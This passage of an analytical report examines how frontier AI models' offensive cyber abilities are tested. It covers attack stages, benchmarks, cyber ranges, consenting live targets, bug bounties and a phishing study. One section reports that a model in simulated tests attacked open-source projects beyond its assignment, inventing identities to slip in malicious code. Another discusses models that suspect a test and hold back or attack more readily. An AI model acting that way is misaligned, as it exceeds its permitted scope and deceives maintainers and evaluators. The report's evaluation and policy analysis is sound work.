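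Every step on that list has at least one entry, but even several entries can leave out much of what attackers do at that step. The reconnaissance entries cover machines, networks and websites, but not a company's staff or suppliers. Lockheed Martin's scheme also has no separate step for acquiring infrastructure, so a set of tests mapped onto it can look complete even if none of them requires a model to obtain a server.

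The system cards of 2026 focus more on exploitation. OpenAI tested Astra on six automated benchmarks with about 1,400 tasks in total, all of which involve finding flaws, exploiting them or working out what a compiled program does. Multi-stage attacks appear only in Irregular's tests, which include ten long scenarios and 22 short challenges. The summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 names four hacking evaluations, and all four concern software flaws.

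AISI's 96 narrow tasks have a similar emphasis. Its ranges also cover the middle of an attack, after initial access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

Criminals use AI for a different mix of tasks than evaluators test. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. It found that 84.4% had used AI to help avoid detection and 69% to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% to move through a victim's network. The sample covers only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and it doesn't show how often their attacks worked. Even so, it suggests that evaluators test criminals' most common use of AI, avoiding detection, far less than they test exploitation.

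### What a realistic test of each stage would need

A legal barrier matters only if evaluators would run the test without it. The last column of the table gives a judgment for each stage on whether they would.

| Stage | What current tests cover | What a realistic test would touch | Main barrier | If it were legal, would evaluators run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target research | Scanning test networks; written questions | Real firms' websites, staff profiles and internet-facing machines | Safety rules on internet access; difficulty of scoring | Yes, with good monitoring; much of it is legal now |
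| Acquiring infrastructure | Writing malware; very little on accounts or servers | Hosting companies, public registries, strangers' computers | Contract for false sign-ups; law for hijacked machines and planted packages | Sign-ups and harmless packages, probably; hijacking, no |
| Initial access | Software flaws, in great depth; little deception of people | Live systems and the employees who use them | Research ethics; clients' reluctance | Some would, and a client can already consent |
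| Establishing a foothold | 203 tasks in a benchmark published in September 2026 | Little that a laboratory copy lacks | Engineering | They already can |
| Spreading through the network | Ranges and long scenarios | A working company network and its outside accounts | Cost and clients' reluctance; law for outside accounts | On a client's own network, yes |
| Avoiding detection | A few challenges; some ranges with automated defenders | Security staff who do not know of the test, for weeks | Cost, time and clients' reluctance | Yes, but rarely; a client can already consent |
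| Remote command | A few techniques, mostly inside test networks | Outside servers and captured relays | Engineering; law for strangers' relays | With their own servers, yes; with strangers' machines, no |
| Final effect | Retrieving a flag or copying planted data | Live services, real records and ransom payments | Fear of harm; law for extortion | No |

### Real targets and borrowed machines

Researching a real company is mostly lawful, although European and British data-protection law may apply once an agent compiles profiles of named employees. Since the incidents of July 2026, the evaluators' own rule that tests run offline by default has been a stronger barrier. Scoring is also difficult, because a captured flag proves that an agent has broken into a machine, but only an insider can judge whether a dossier on a company is accurate and useful. A consenting company could grade the dossier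 itself. Evaluators would probably run this test if they trusted their monitoring, and changing hacking law would do little to increase that trust.

An attacker who rents a server under a false name breaks the host's terms, and commits fraud if they pay with a stolen card. The barrier to testing this stage is mainly contractual, and one willing host could remove it by inviting an agent to try to get past its sign-up checks with invented identities and test cards. This would test most of the same skill, and the host would learn something about its own defences. OpenAI's card for Astra lists no such test, although Guru and colleagues saw criminals use models to automate account management.

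An AI company would be very unlikely to hijack a dental practice's computer to complete a benchmark, even if Congress allowed it, because the computer would still hold patients' records. An evaluator can measure the technical part of such a hijacking by putting neglected computers on a cyber range and leaving the agent to find them.

### Real people and public packages

Since an employer can authorize deceptive messages to its own staff, research ethics is usually a tighter limit than hacking law. Ethics boards generally expect participants to agree beforehand or, if the study depends on deception, to learn the truth afterwards. An agent that improvises is harder for a board to review because nobody can approve its messages in advance, and it might threaten a junior employee with dismissal or invent a sick relative. A long deception resembles a serious attack more closely than a single email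 does, but it is harder to justify to the person deceived, and looser hacking laws would not change that.

AISI has tested a related behaviour without involving real people. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes hacking exercises in which other models simulated everything Astra's tools returned, including responses from the internet and from open-source maintainers. Astra pursued attacks on projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not address internet access, and in two of 500 when they prohibited it. It invented identities and made honest contributions to earn trust before submitting malicious code.

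This test measured how often the model would attempt such an attack. It is much weaker evidence of whether the attack would succeed, because a simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. Astra also often recognised that the environment might be simulated, which could have changed its behaviour.

A test on a public software registry would give better evidence of success, and the law is a real obstacle to it. No responsible evaluator would publish a destructive package, even if it were legal, but one might publish a harmless package that only reports back when someone installs it. This test would measure how many strangers an agent can mislead and how quickly the registry reacts. Even a harmless package runs code on the computers of people who thought they were installing something else, so the evaluator would risk liability under the CFAA or the CMA. If the law allowed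 it and the registry cooperated, some evaluators would probably run this test.

### Defenders who are not expecting a test

A company's directors can authorize an attack on its own network without warning the security staff. But it is hard to find directors who will let an AI agent attack live systems while their defenders pursue it and possibly miss a real intruder. There are easier substitutes. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), for example, adds AI defenders that change the network during the attack. These defenders cannot reproduce the habits of a particular security team, but they do give an agent a reason to avoid detection.

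Better tests of evasion would be valuable because models seem uneven at it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% on short challenges in network attack and in exploitation, but 52% in evasion, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51%. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in an early Gemini model, which succeeded on 40% of challenges about staying undetected and 6.25% of exploitation challenges. These results show that a model's exploitation score is a poor guide to its evasion ability, though they can't be read as a trend because the two sets of challenges differ.

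Testing whether a model can stay hidden for weeks raises further problems, and time is a larger one than the price of running the model. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with two recent Claude models. But staff have to monitor a dangerous run throughout, and developers usually want results before a release. Gooding notes that Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, had a three-day window.

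Part of the problem has an engineering solution. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent limited access to a machine that is already compromised and the task of making sure it can get back in. The evaluator then cancels the original login, restarts services, ends processes or reboots the machine, depending on the task. Hidden checks test whether the agent still has access and whether the agent damaged the machine's legitimate work.

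With three attempts at each task, agents succeeded on 27.6% to 44.8% of the core tasks. The top figure excludes 22 tasks that the safety policy of OpenAI's coding tool blocked on every attempt. Agents often wrote a valid configuration file but failed to get the operating system to apply it. On 128 tasks with security controls on, success fell to between 5.5% and 13.3%. An attacker must survive a reboot to keep access for a month, but surviving one doesn't show that the attacker could also evade analysts reading the logs for that long.

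### Collecting the money

Most tests end when the agent retrieves a flag or copies a planted database. A criminal would still have to work out which records are damaging, negotiate a ransom and receive the payment without being identified. The law forbids extortion and money laundering, but evaluators would not extort a real company even if it were legal. They can test parts of this stage with invented records and a colleague who plays the victim.

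This gap may matter less than the others for now. Guru and colleagues describe an espionage campaign in which an AI agent did much of the work of entering and exploring victims' networks, while a person directed the final removal of data. Attackers can do the last step themselves, and may prefer to when money is involved.

### How much of this is due to the law?

The best argument for blaming the law starts with the expense of getting consent. In a case like the logistics firm's, finding and persuading every outside owner is expensive because the law gives each of them a right to refuse. The budget problem may therefore be partly a legal problem. Caution may also be partly a response to the law, since a developer that cuts off internet access protects itself from lawsuits as well as protecting strangers.

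Evaluators may be interested in tests that nobody has proposed. If an evaluator's lawyers would reject a live supply-chain test, the evaluator has no reason to design one, estimate its cost or take it to an ethics board. If the law changed, some of these tests might turn out to be cheaper and safer than people now assume.

The main evidence that the law is not the reason comes from stages that evaluators could always test lawfully. Anyone can practise keeping a foothold on their own machine or sending commands to it from their own server. DFRLab recommended testing standards for the different phases of an attack in its early mapping of AI to those phases. Yet Chen and colleagues describe their benchmark, published in September 2026, as the first dedicated to installation and persistence. Anti-hacking law cannot explain that delay, and a likelier explanation is that exploitation is easier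 to test, because published flaws provide ready-made problems and evaluators can confirm success by checking whether the agent captured a flag.

The other reason to doubt that changing the law would fill the gaps is that some of the missing tests could harm people. Using hijacked relays, publishing destructive packages and making real ransom demands are illegal largely because of that harm, and evaluators would have the same reason to avoid them if they were legal. Of the gaps considered here, publishing a harmless package on a public registry is the clearest case of a test that evaluators would probably run if the law allowed it.

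The law seems to explain a minority of the gaps between stages, but it is a bigger obstacle to testing all the stages together. An evaluator can study sign-up checks with one partner and evasion with another, but a single run from choosing a target to the final effect, on real systems and with real intermediaries, would need consent from everyone involved at once. Evaluators therefore have to infer from separate results whether a whole attack would succeed.

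### How a missing stage distorts the estimate

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests put a model's success at 80% for initial access and 90% each for establishing a foothold, spreading and the final effect. The product is 58%, but it leaves out target research, acquiring infrastructure, avoiding detection and remote command, which nobody has measured.

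| Assumed success in each of the four unmeasured stages | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100%, which is what leaving them out amounts to | 58% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 50% | 3.6% |
| 0% in any one of them | 0% |

The measured scores are the same in every row. An evaluator who ignores the missing stages assumes that the model never fails at them, and so overstates the model's ability to attack on its own. Treating the lack of evidence as a lack of ability understates it, because the estimate becomes zero.

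If a criminal researches the target and rents the servers himself, those two stages might be close to certain. With 50% for each of the other two unmeasured stages, the attack's chance of success then rises from 3.6% to about 15%. Even 3.6% may be enough for a criminal with many targets, who could expect three or four successes from attacks on 100 similar firms. Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI makes this kind of attack profitable because each extra attempt costs little.

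The measured rates may be too high or too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that scores can be too high if a model saw the test problems in training, and that outsiders using better supporting software have reportedly drawn out more ability than pre-release tests found. A sealed network can also make a stage harder than it would be in a real attack.

Some researchers fill the missing stages with expert judgment. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different attacks, each divided into MITRE tactics. For one of them, nine security experts estimated how AI would change the chance of success, given a model's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. The researchers also used AI models to simulate experts and produce estimates at a larger scale.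 This method makes the assumptions visible, so others can dispute them. But neither benchmark tests whether a model can hide for a month, so estimates for that kind of step depend heavily on the experts' beliefs. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Why the stages are not independent

Multiplying separately measured scores is correct only if success at one stage does not affect the chances at the next, which is not true of real targets. Suppose half of all firms are careless and half are careful. At a careless firm, a model has a 90% chance of getting in and, once in, a 90% chance of staying hidden. At a careful firm, both chances are 10%. The average for each stage is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 25% chance of doing both. The true figure is 41%, because the firms that are easy to enter are also easy to hide in.

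Dependence can also lower the true figure. An agent that tries thousands of passwords may get in quickly but alert the defenders. On a range with no penalty for alerts, it can then score higher on later stages than it would on a defended network. Early success can mislead for other reasons too. *RangeFactory* (2026) reports a substantial gap between early compromise and a sustained advance in tests on 1,148 simulated networks.

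Irregular's results provide a rough check on whether multiplying a model's short-task scores predicts its success in long scenarios. The product of GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores for network attack, exploitation and evasion is 41%, but the model succeeded in only 27% of its attempts at the long scenarios. For Astra, the product is 52% and the success rate was 59%. The product was therefore too high for Sol and too low for Astra. The comparison cannot show how the skills interact, because the scenarios contain different tasks and may not require all three skills equally.

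A Bayesian network handles this better. It links events in a diagram and gives the probability of each event for every combination of the events it depends on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recommends these networks for multi-stage cyberattacks because they can represent how later stages depend on earlier ones, which some simpler risk models miss. But they need more data. In the example of careless and careful firms, an evaluator would need to know how often agents stay hidden after a quiet entry and how often after a noisy one, and separate tests of entry and hiding don't provide either number.

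OpenAI did not need these numbers to classify Astra as Critical, because finding and exploiting unknown flaws can meet the threshold by itself, and the company's benchmarks cover those skills best. To rule out the Critical level, a developer would also have to show that its model could not carry out a novel attack from start to finish, so the untested stages would matter a great deal.

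## How well do cyber ranges stand in for real networks?

OpenAI's newest models have beaten Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has built. The simulated company network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

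Zero Energy imitates the systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. The network has separate parts for general business, administration and research. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that blocks or reports suspicious programs).

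Each model started without a login, on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools. The model's only instruction was to obtain the password hash of the research network's main administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on a Windows network an attacker can often use it in place of the password.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reports compare those five hours with the five months it took to build the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that passing a test and building one are different tasks.

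### How AISI builds and scores a range

AISI's older ranges are scripted, meaning that experts arrange machines, services and flaws so that each step of the attack leads to the next. The model starts with access to the network. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and ends when the model has taken over the whole network. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system (the computers that run physical machinery).

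AISI gives the model a fixed token budget, usually runs the test ten times, and reports the average number of steps completed and how many runs reached the end. Counting steps lets AISI compare models that never finish, but the steps vary a lot in difficulty. In AISI's study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for the whole attack, so the run completed about two-thirds of the steps but less than half of the work, measured in expert time. The total is uncertain, since AISI's later posts put it at about 20 hours.

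A low step count also doesn't show why a model failed. AISI notes that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long operation going. In the second case, better supporting software might get the model further even if its hacking skills stayed the same.

### From two steps to all 32

The study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Newer models got further on the same token budget, and all seven gained from a larger one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps, and the study found no plateau. An attacker can get these gains by paying for more tokens, which takes no technical skill.

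| Model on The Last Ones | Token budget | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

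Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from a tenfold increase in its token budget. If that pattern continued, the model would need around a billion tokens to match the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million. Switching to Mythos Preview therefore helped about as much as giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens, and perhaps more, because the later steps are harder.

With ten runs per version, Mythos Preview's rise from three complete attacks to six could be chance, but the later version also did better on Cooling Tower. It completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions by any model, while the first version never completed it. In the earlier study, the most recent models had averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the range's seven steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the first version got stuck in the ordinary office part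 of the network, so its attempts did not test its skill with industrial equipment.

Cheaper models are some months behind. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's filters. At roughly $46 a run, it gets about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, does less well but costs $1.19 a run, so an attacker could afford to try it on many networks.

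### Why AISI stopped planting a way in

A scripted range always has a solution, but an attacker may spend a week on a real company's network and find nothing usable. The experts who write the script also tend to choose flaws they already know how to exploit, so a model can get a perfect score without inventing anything.

Zero Energy has no planted route, and AISI saw behaviour there that it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Their work drew on cryptography and operating system internals.

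The drawback is a coarser score, because steps are hard to count along a route that nobody planned. The main result is whether the model reached the goal, with time and cost as finer measures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but that result alone shows little about how close it came. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

A misconfigured router in AISI's range let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside it, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI therefore treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

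Real administrators make mistakes like this too, so it is realistic for a model to exploit one. But the 23 successful runs don't show how often the models would have got in without it. The runs also all took place on one network, so they show that the Astra models reliably beat Zero Energy but are weaker evidence of how the models would do against other hardened networks. RangeFactory's 1,148 simulated networks are far more varied, but nobody could spend five months securing each one.

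### How hardened was the hardened network?

Zorz and Thesis9 list several other differences between Zero Energy and a typical company's network, most of which have little to do with anti-hacking law.

| Difference | Likely effect on the model's success rate | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds to alerts | Raises it | Human or AI defenders |
| Some Windows protections are off, including Credential Guard, which makes it harder to steal logins from a machine's memory | Raises it | Engineering, since the protections worked badly with AISI's virtual machines |
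| Patches date from before September 2026 | Raises it, though many companies are just as slow | Regular updates |
| The model only has to obtain one password hash | Raises it | A longer task, such as finding and copying particular files |
| Few machines and no forgotten old systems | Unclear, because there are fewer ways in but also less to search | Money and time |
| No cloud services | Unclear, for the same reason | Cooperation from a cloud provider |
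| No real users | Probably lowers it, because there is nobody to deceive | Volunteers or simulated users |
| No internet access | Lowers it | Reliable control over what agents can reach |

Both conditions of OpenAI's Critical threshold depend on whether the target is hardened. According to Thesis9, AISI thinks its results support the rating because, given only a broad goal, the models devised and carried out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real products with no planted flaws and saw no success against fully hardened targets. The model solved 63% of the challenges Irregular rated easy, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, but none in the top tier, "Elite".

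These findings are compatible. The examples Irregular describes concern single products, such as a database and a phone, but a network can be weak because of how its products are combined, even if each one is sound. Zero Energy also lacked some protections that a careful company would have. Irregular's tests were missing protections too, since its browser challenge ran without the sandbox that would normally contain the attack.

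AISI's conclusion seems right about novelty, but "end-to-end" is a more generous description. The attack started from what amounted to a foothold, met no response and ended when the model had the hash.

### Would a security team have stopped the attack?

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It planned to add monitoring, detection software and real-time response. The Astra models reached their goal on Zero Energy despite its detection software, but setting off an alarm still had no consequences.

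The length of the runs gives a rough idea of how a response by defenders might change the outcome. GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent 15.4 hours on the network, partly on experiments against protected services, and failed experiments tend to leave traces in logs. A team checking its alerts during the working day would have had a fair chance of noticing. GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would have given the team nearly two days. But the fastest run could have started after the staff went home and finished before they came back. Greater speed might therefore decide whether an attack on a defended network succeeds, while on an undefended range it only saves money.

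Measurements from defended tests are scarce and mostly indirect. On CyberPersistBench, the benchmark for keeping a foothold, success rates were much lower on tasks with security controls switched on. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did more than twice as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on long attack scenarios but no better on evasion. An undefended range would show the improvement on long attacks but not the lack of improvement in evasion. A cleaner experiment would run the same model on the same network with and without a security team, and count how many fewer attempts succeed when the team is present.

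AI defenders, such as those in Dynamic Cyber Ranges, cost less than people and can work through the night. But they may defend a range better than a real company would defend its network. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A real company has to worry that an automatic response will cut off its customers, a risk that doesn't exist in a range.

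Another option is to measure how detectable the model's activity is. The consultancy Booz Allen scores models from network traffic, machine logs and intrusion-detection records rather than from the model's own account. An evaluator could use such records to estimate how many attacks would have failed if a team had responded within an hour of the first serious alert. The estimate would be imperfect, because a model that lost one connection might find another, and a model instructed to avoid detection might never have triggered the alert.

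### Does it matter if the model suspects a test?

A simulated company can be easy to recognise because it has no real users and little of the clutter that builds up on a working network. GPT-6 Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation during AISI's supply-chain tests, and a model might well suspect the same on a cyber range.

A model that suspects it is being tested could score lower if it holds back to look less dangerous. It could also score higher, because it will expect a solution to exist and may keep trying long after a real attacker would have moved on to another company. It may also attack more readily if it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's replays of its Opus 4.7 incident suggest that such beliefs can matter.

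GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, so it cannot have been hiding its ability to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could have been deliberate, although a lack of time or tokens is a simpler explanation.

A model may attack more readily in a test than on a real network. This is a smaller problem for measuring capability than for testing what a model would do on its own initiative. A criminal can tell the model that the target is a practice range, and a model that believes this will behave much as it did for the evaluator. Evaluators could measure the effect by running the same range twice, first with obvious signs of a simulation and then with as few as possible.

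### Do ranges overstate or understate what a model can do?

It depends on the target, and many real companies are easier to attack than Zero Energy. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software meant for security testing, often with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Models that reached real systems during evaluations over the summer also mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Zero Energy is probably too hard to show whether a model could attack targets like these. The Last Ones resembles them more closely, apart from the access it gives the model at the start.

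The timing of the rise fits the range results reasonably well. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April, and AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, so comparable open models would arrive between August and November. This evidence is only suggestive, because AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat Mythos Preview's jump, and the attackers' software may have mattered more than the models.

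The argument that ranges overstate ability is much stronger for well-run networks. A bank with current patches, Credential Guard switched on and analysts on duty at night has several of the defences that Zero Energy lacked. As Thesis9 notes, the test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause real damage on a live network.

Ranges probably understate what a model can do for a criminal who can pick the weakest of a thousand firms, and probably overstate what it can do for a spy who needs to get into one well-guarded ministry. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the progress of these models as changing the risk to all organisations. That seems sensible, since few organisations know which kind of attacker they will face.

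AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", much as OpenAI treats its own results as a lower bound. The result is a lower bound on the models' skill, but not on their success against the bank, where defenders can also act.

### Which legal problems remain?

Evaluators don't need outsiders' consent to test in a sealed range, but export controls on attack tools still apply. Other legal problems return when evaluators make the range more realistic by adding internet access, commercial software or copies of real systems.

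AISI tightened its controls on internet access after the July incident, and it ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November with the internet switched off. The restriction may have made little difference here, because the models could build or repair the tools they needed. It would matter much more on a range that began with researching a target or renting a server.

A realistic range needs the commercial software that companies use, such as Windows, but many licences forbid users to take a program apart to see how it works. American courts have upheld such terms. The EU's software directive, 2009/24, lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it, whatever the contract says, but allows decompilation (turning the program back into readable code) only for narrow purposes. An AI agent that chooses its own methods may decompile a program for other purposes.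 Some licences also forbid publishing test results without the vendor's approval, which could stop an evaluator from naming the security product that a model defeated.

Real products can also contain flaws that nobody knew about. GPT-6 Astra found several in Irregular's tests, including one in a widely deployed database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. The same flaw exists wherever else that database runs. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those who maintain the software and has withheld the technical details. Withholding them is responsible, but it means outsiders cannot yet check the most impressive results.

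The most faithful range would be a copy of a real company's network. Suppose the logistics firm gives an evaluator copies of its booking and dispatch systems. It first has to remove its customers' records, or find a basis in data-protection law for sharing them, and check that its software licences allow a second copy. Saved passwords and access keys are a greater danger because they may still work. If the dispatch system holds a live key for a payment service, an agent with internet access could use it to enter that service, whose owner never agreed to the test. The firm can replace the keys with dummies, and the evaluator can build a simulated payment service that accepts them, but each replacement makes the copy a little less like the original.

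Evaluators cannot copy some systems. Most organisations now use cloud services to check their employees' logins, and AISI calls a network without them "unusual today". These services run on the provider's machines. An evaluator can open test accounts with the provider and connect them to the range, but part of the range is then a production system that other customers use, and the agent must follow the provider's rules.

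## What do consenting live targets and recorded attacks show?

Even the best copy of a company's network leaves something out, so an evaluator can instead ask the owner for permission to attack the real one, or study attacks that criminals and spies have already carried out. With permission, the evaluator controls the test but usually has to leave out the parts of an attack that depend on surprise or involve strangers. Real attacks include those parts, but often only the attackers know how many attempts failed.

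### AI agents against professionals on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had AI agents and ten professional testers look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks. About 8,000 machines were in scope, all in real use.

The university has a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out what people may do when they look for flaws in its systems and protects those who follow it. The researchers relied on that policy and worked closely with the university's IT staff. An ethics board approved the study, since the researchers were recording the professionals' screens. Permission covered 12 sub-networks. Suppliers' systems, cloud providers and the rest of the university were off limits, as were phishing, destroying data and anything likely to interrupt a service. A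 researcher watched every agent throughout and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. No agent left the permitted sub-networks.

Everyone started with a student-level account and a machine running Kali Linux. The professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work over four days. The researchers also built their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other models working in parallel. Another component tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. Two versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

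Each valid flaw earned 1 to 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. Testers who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it didn't get the exploitation points and also lost points equal to a fifth of them. For example, a server-management system that still accepted the factory password was worth 8 points for severity, 3 for finding it and 3 for exploiting it. Logging in earned 14 points, while only confirming the flaw would have earned 10.4 (8 + 3 − 0.6).

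| Tester | Flaws reported | Share valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, a simpler harness, with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

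On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in the ARTEMIS harness and 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks, the same two combinations scored almost the same, at 48.6% and 45.9%. The researchers think ARTEMIS improves a model's planning but not its knowledge of hacking, and short exercises need little planning. Each pairing of harness and model had only one scored run on the university network, so the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that benchmarks can fail to show differences that matter on a real network.

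The network also contained oddities that the designer of an exercise might not think of. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows machine through the web page of a remote-access device. ARTEMIS had trouble using the graphical page and reported minor faults in the device instead. But it broke into an old server that the professionals could not break into because their browsers would not load its outdated login page.

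The study shows little about avoiding detection, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The scoring also rewards testers for finding many flaws, whereas an attacker may need only one good route to something valuable. The models tested are more than a year old, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

### Searching one's own systems

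An evaluator that attacks its own platform needs permission from few other people. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of the institute's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The target was a separate staging copy with the same detection systems and defences as the production system but no real data. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

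One model found a five-step route to other users' work using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI also asked models to review the platform's source code, which produced the most reports of serious flaws. An experienced engineer judged many of these flaws less serious than reported, or impossible to exploit in practice. Counting such reports would therefore overstate a model's ability to attack the running system.

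This test included cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked, and gave some evidence on detection. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and some unexpected traffic. AISI does not report whether a security team would have reacted in time, or how many attempts failed.

Consent was even simpler in a larger British exercise, because nine government organisations searched code that was already public. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. One flaw would have let an outsider run code on the machine that automates work for an important digital service by posting a specially written comment. Other controls already limited the risk from some of the weaknesses. The exercise is better evidence of AI's value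 to defenders than of its ability to attack, because reading code doesn't show whether a model could exploit a flaw in a live service.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty programme, a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in listed systems and pays for the valid ones. The invitation provides consent in advance, so an evaluator can test an agent on many live systems without negotiating with each owner. The company XBOW tested its AI penetration tester this way. In June 2025 it announced that the agent had reached the top of the American leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes, after submitting nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW's staff checked the reports before submitting them.

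These programmes mostly test target research and initial access. Their rules usually require hunters to stop once they have proved that a flaw exists, and forbid them to deceive staff, read customers' records or disrupt a service. Evaluators therefore rarely see what an agent would do after proving a flaw.

A leaderboard is also a poor measure of how often an agent succeeds, because it leaves out the systems where the agent found nothing. Companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a capable agent can earn little from programmes that many hunters have already searched. An evaluator could avoid both problems by choosing the programmes in advance and publishing every attempt, including failures and duplicates.

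Checking bad reports takes the owners' time. The open-source project curl stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-generated reports. If agents keep sending reports like these, more owners may withdraw their invitations.

### When people are the targets

People who know that a phishing email is coming are no longer typical victims. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers recruited volunteers around university campuses by offering a $5 gift card or donation. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, did not mention phishing or that clicks would be recorded, and explained everything afterwards. An AI system researched each volunteer online and wrote the emails. About 54% of recipients clicked the link in these emails, the same share as for emails written by human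 experts. The share for generic phishing emails was 12%. The researchers also scored the AI's research on its targets, which few evaluations do, and found it accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

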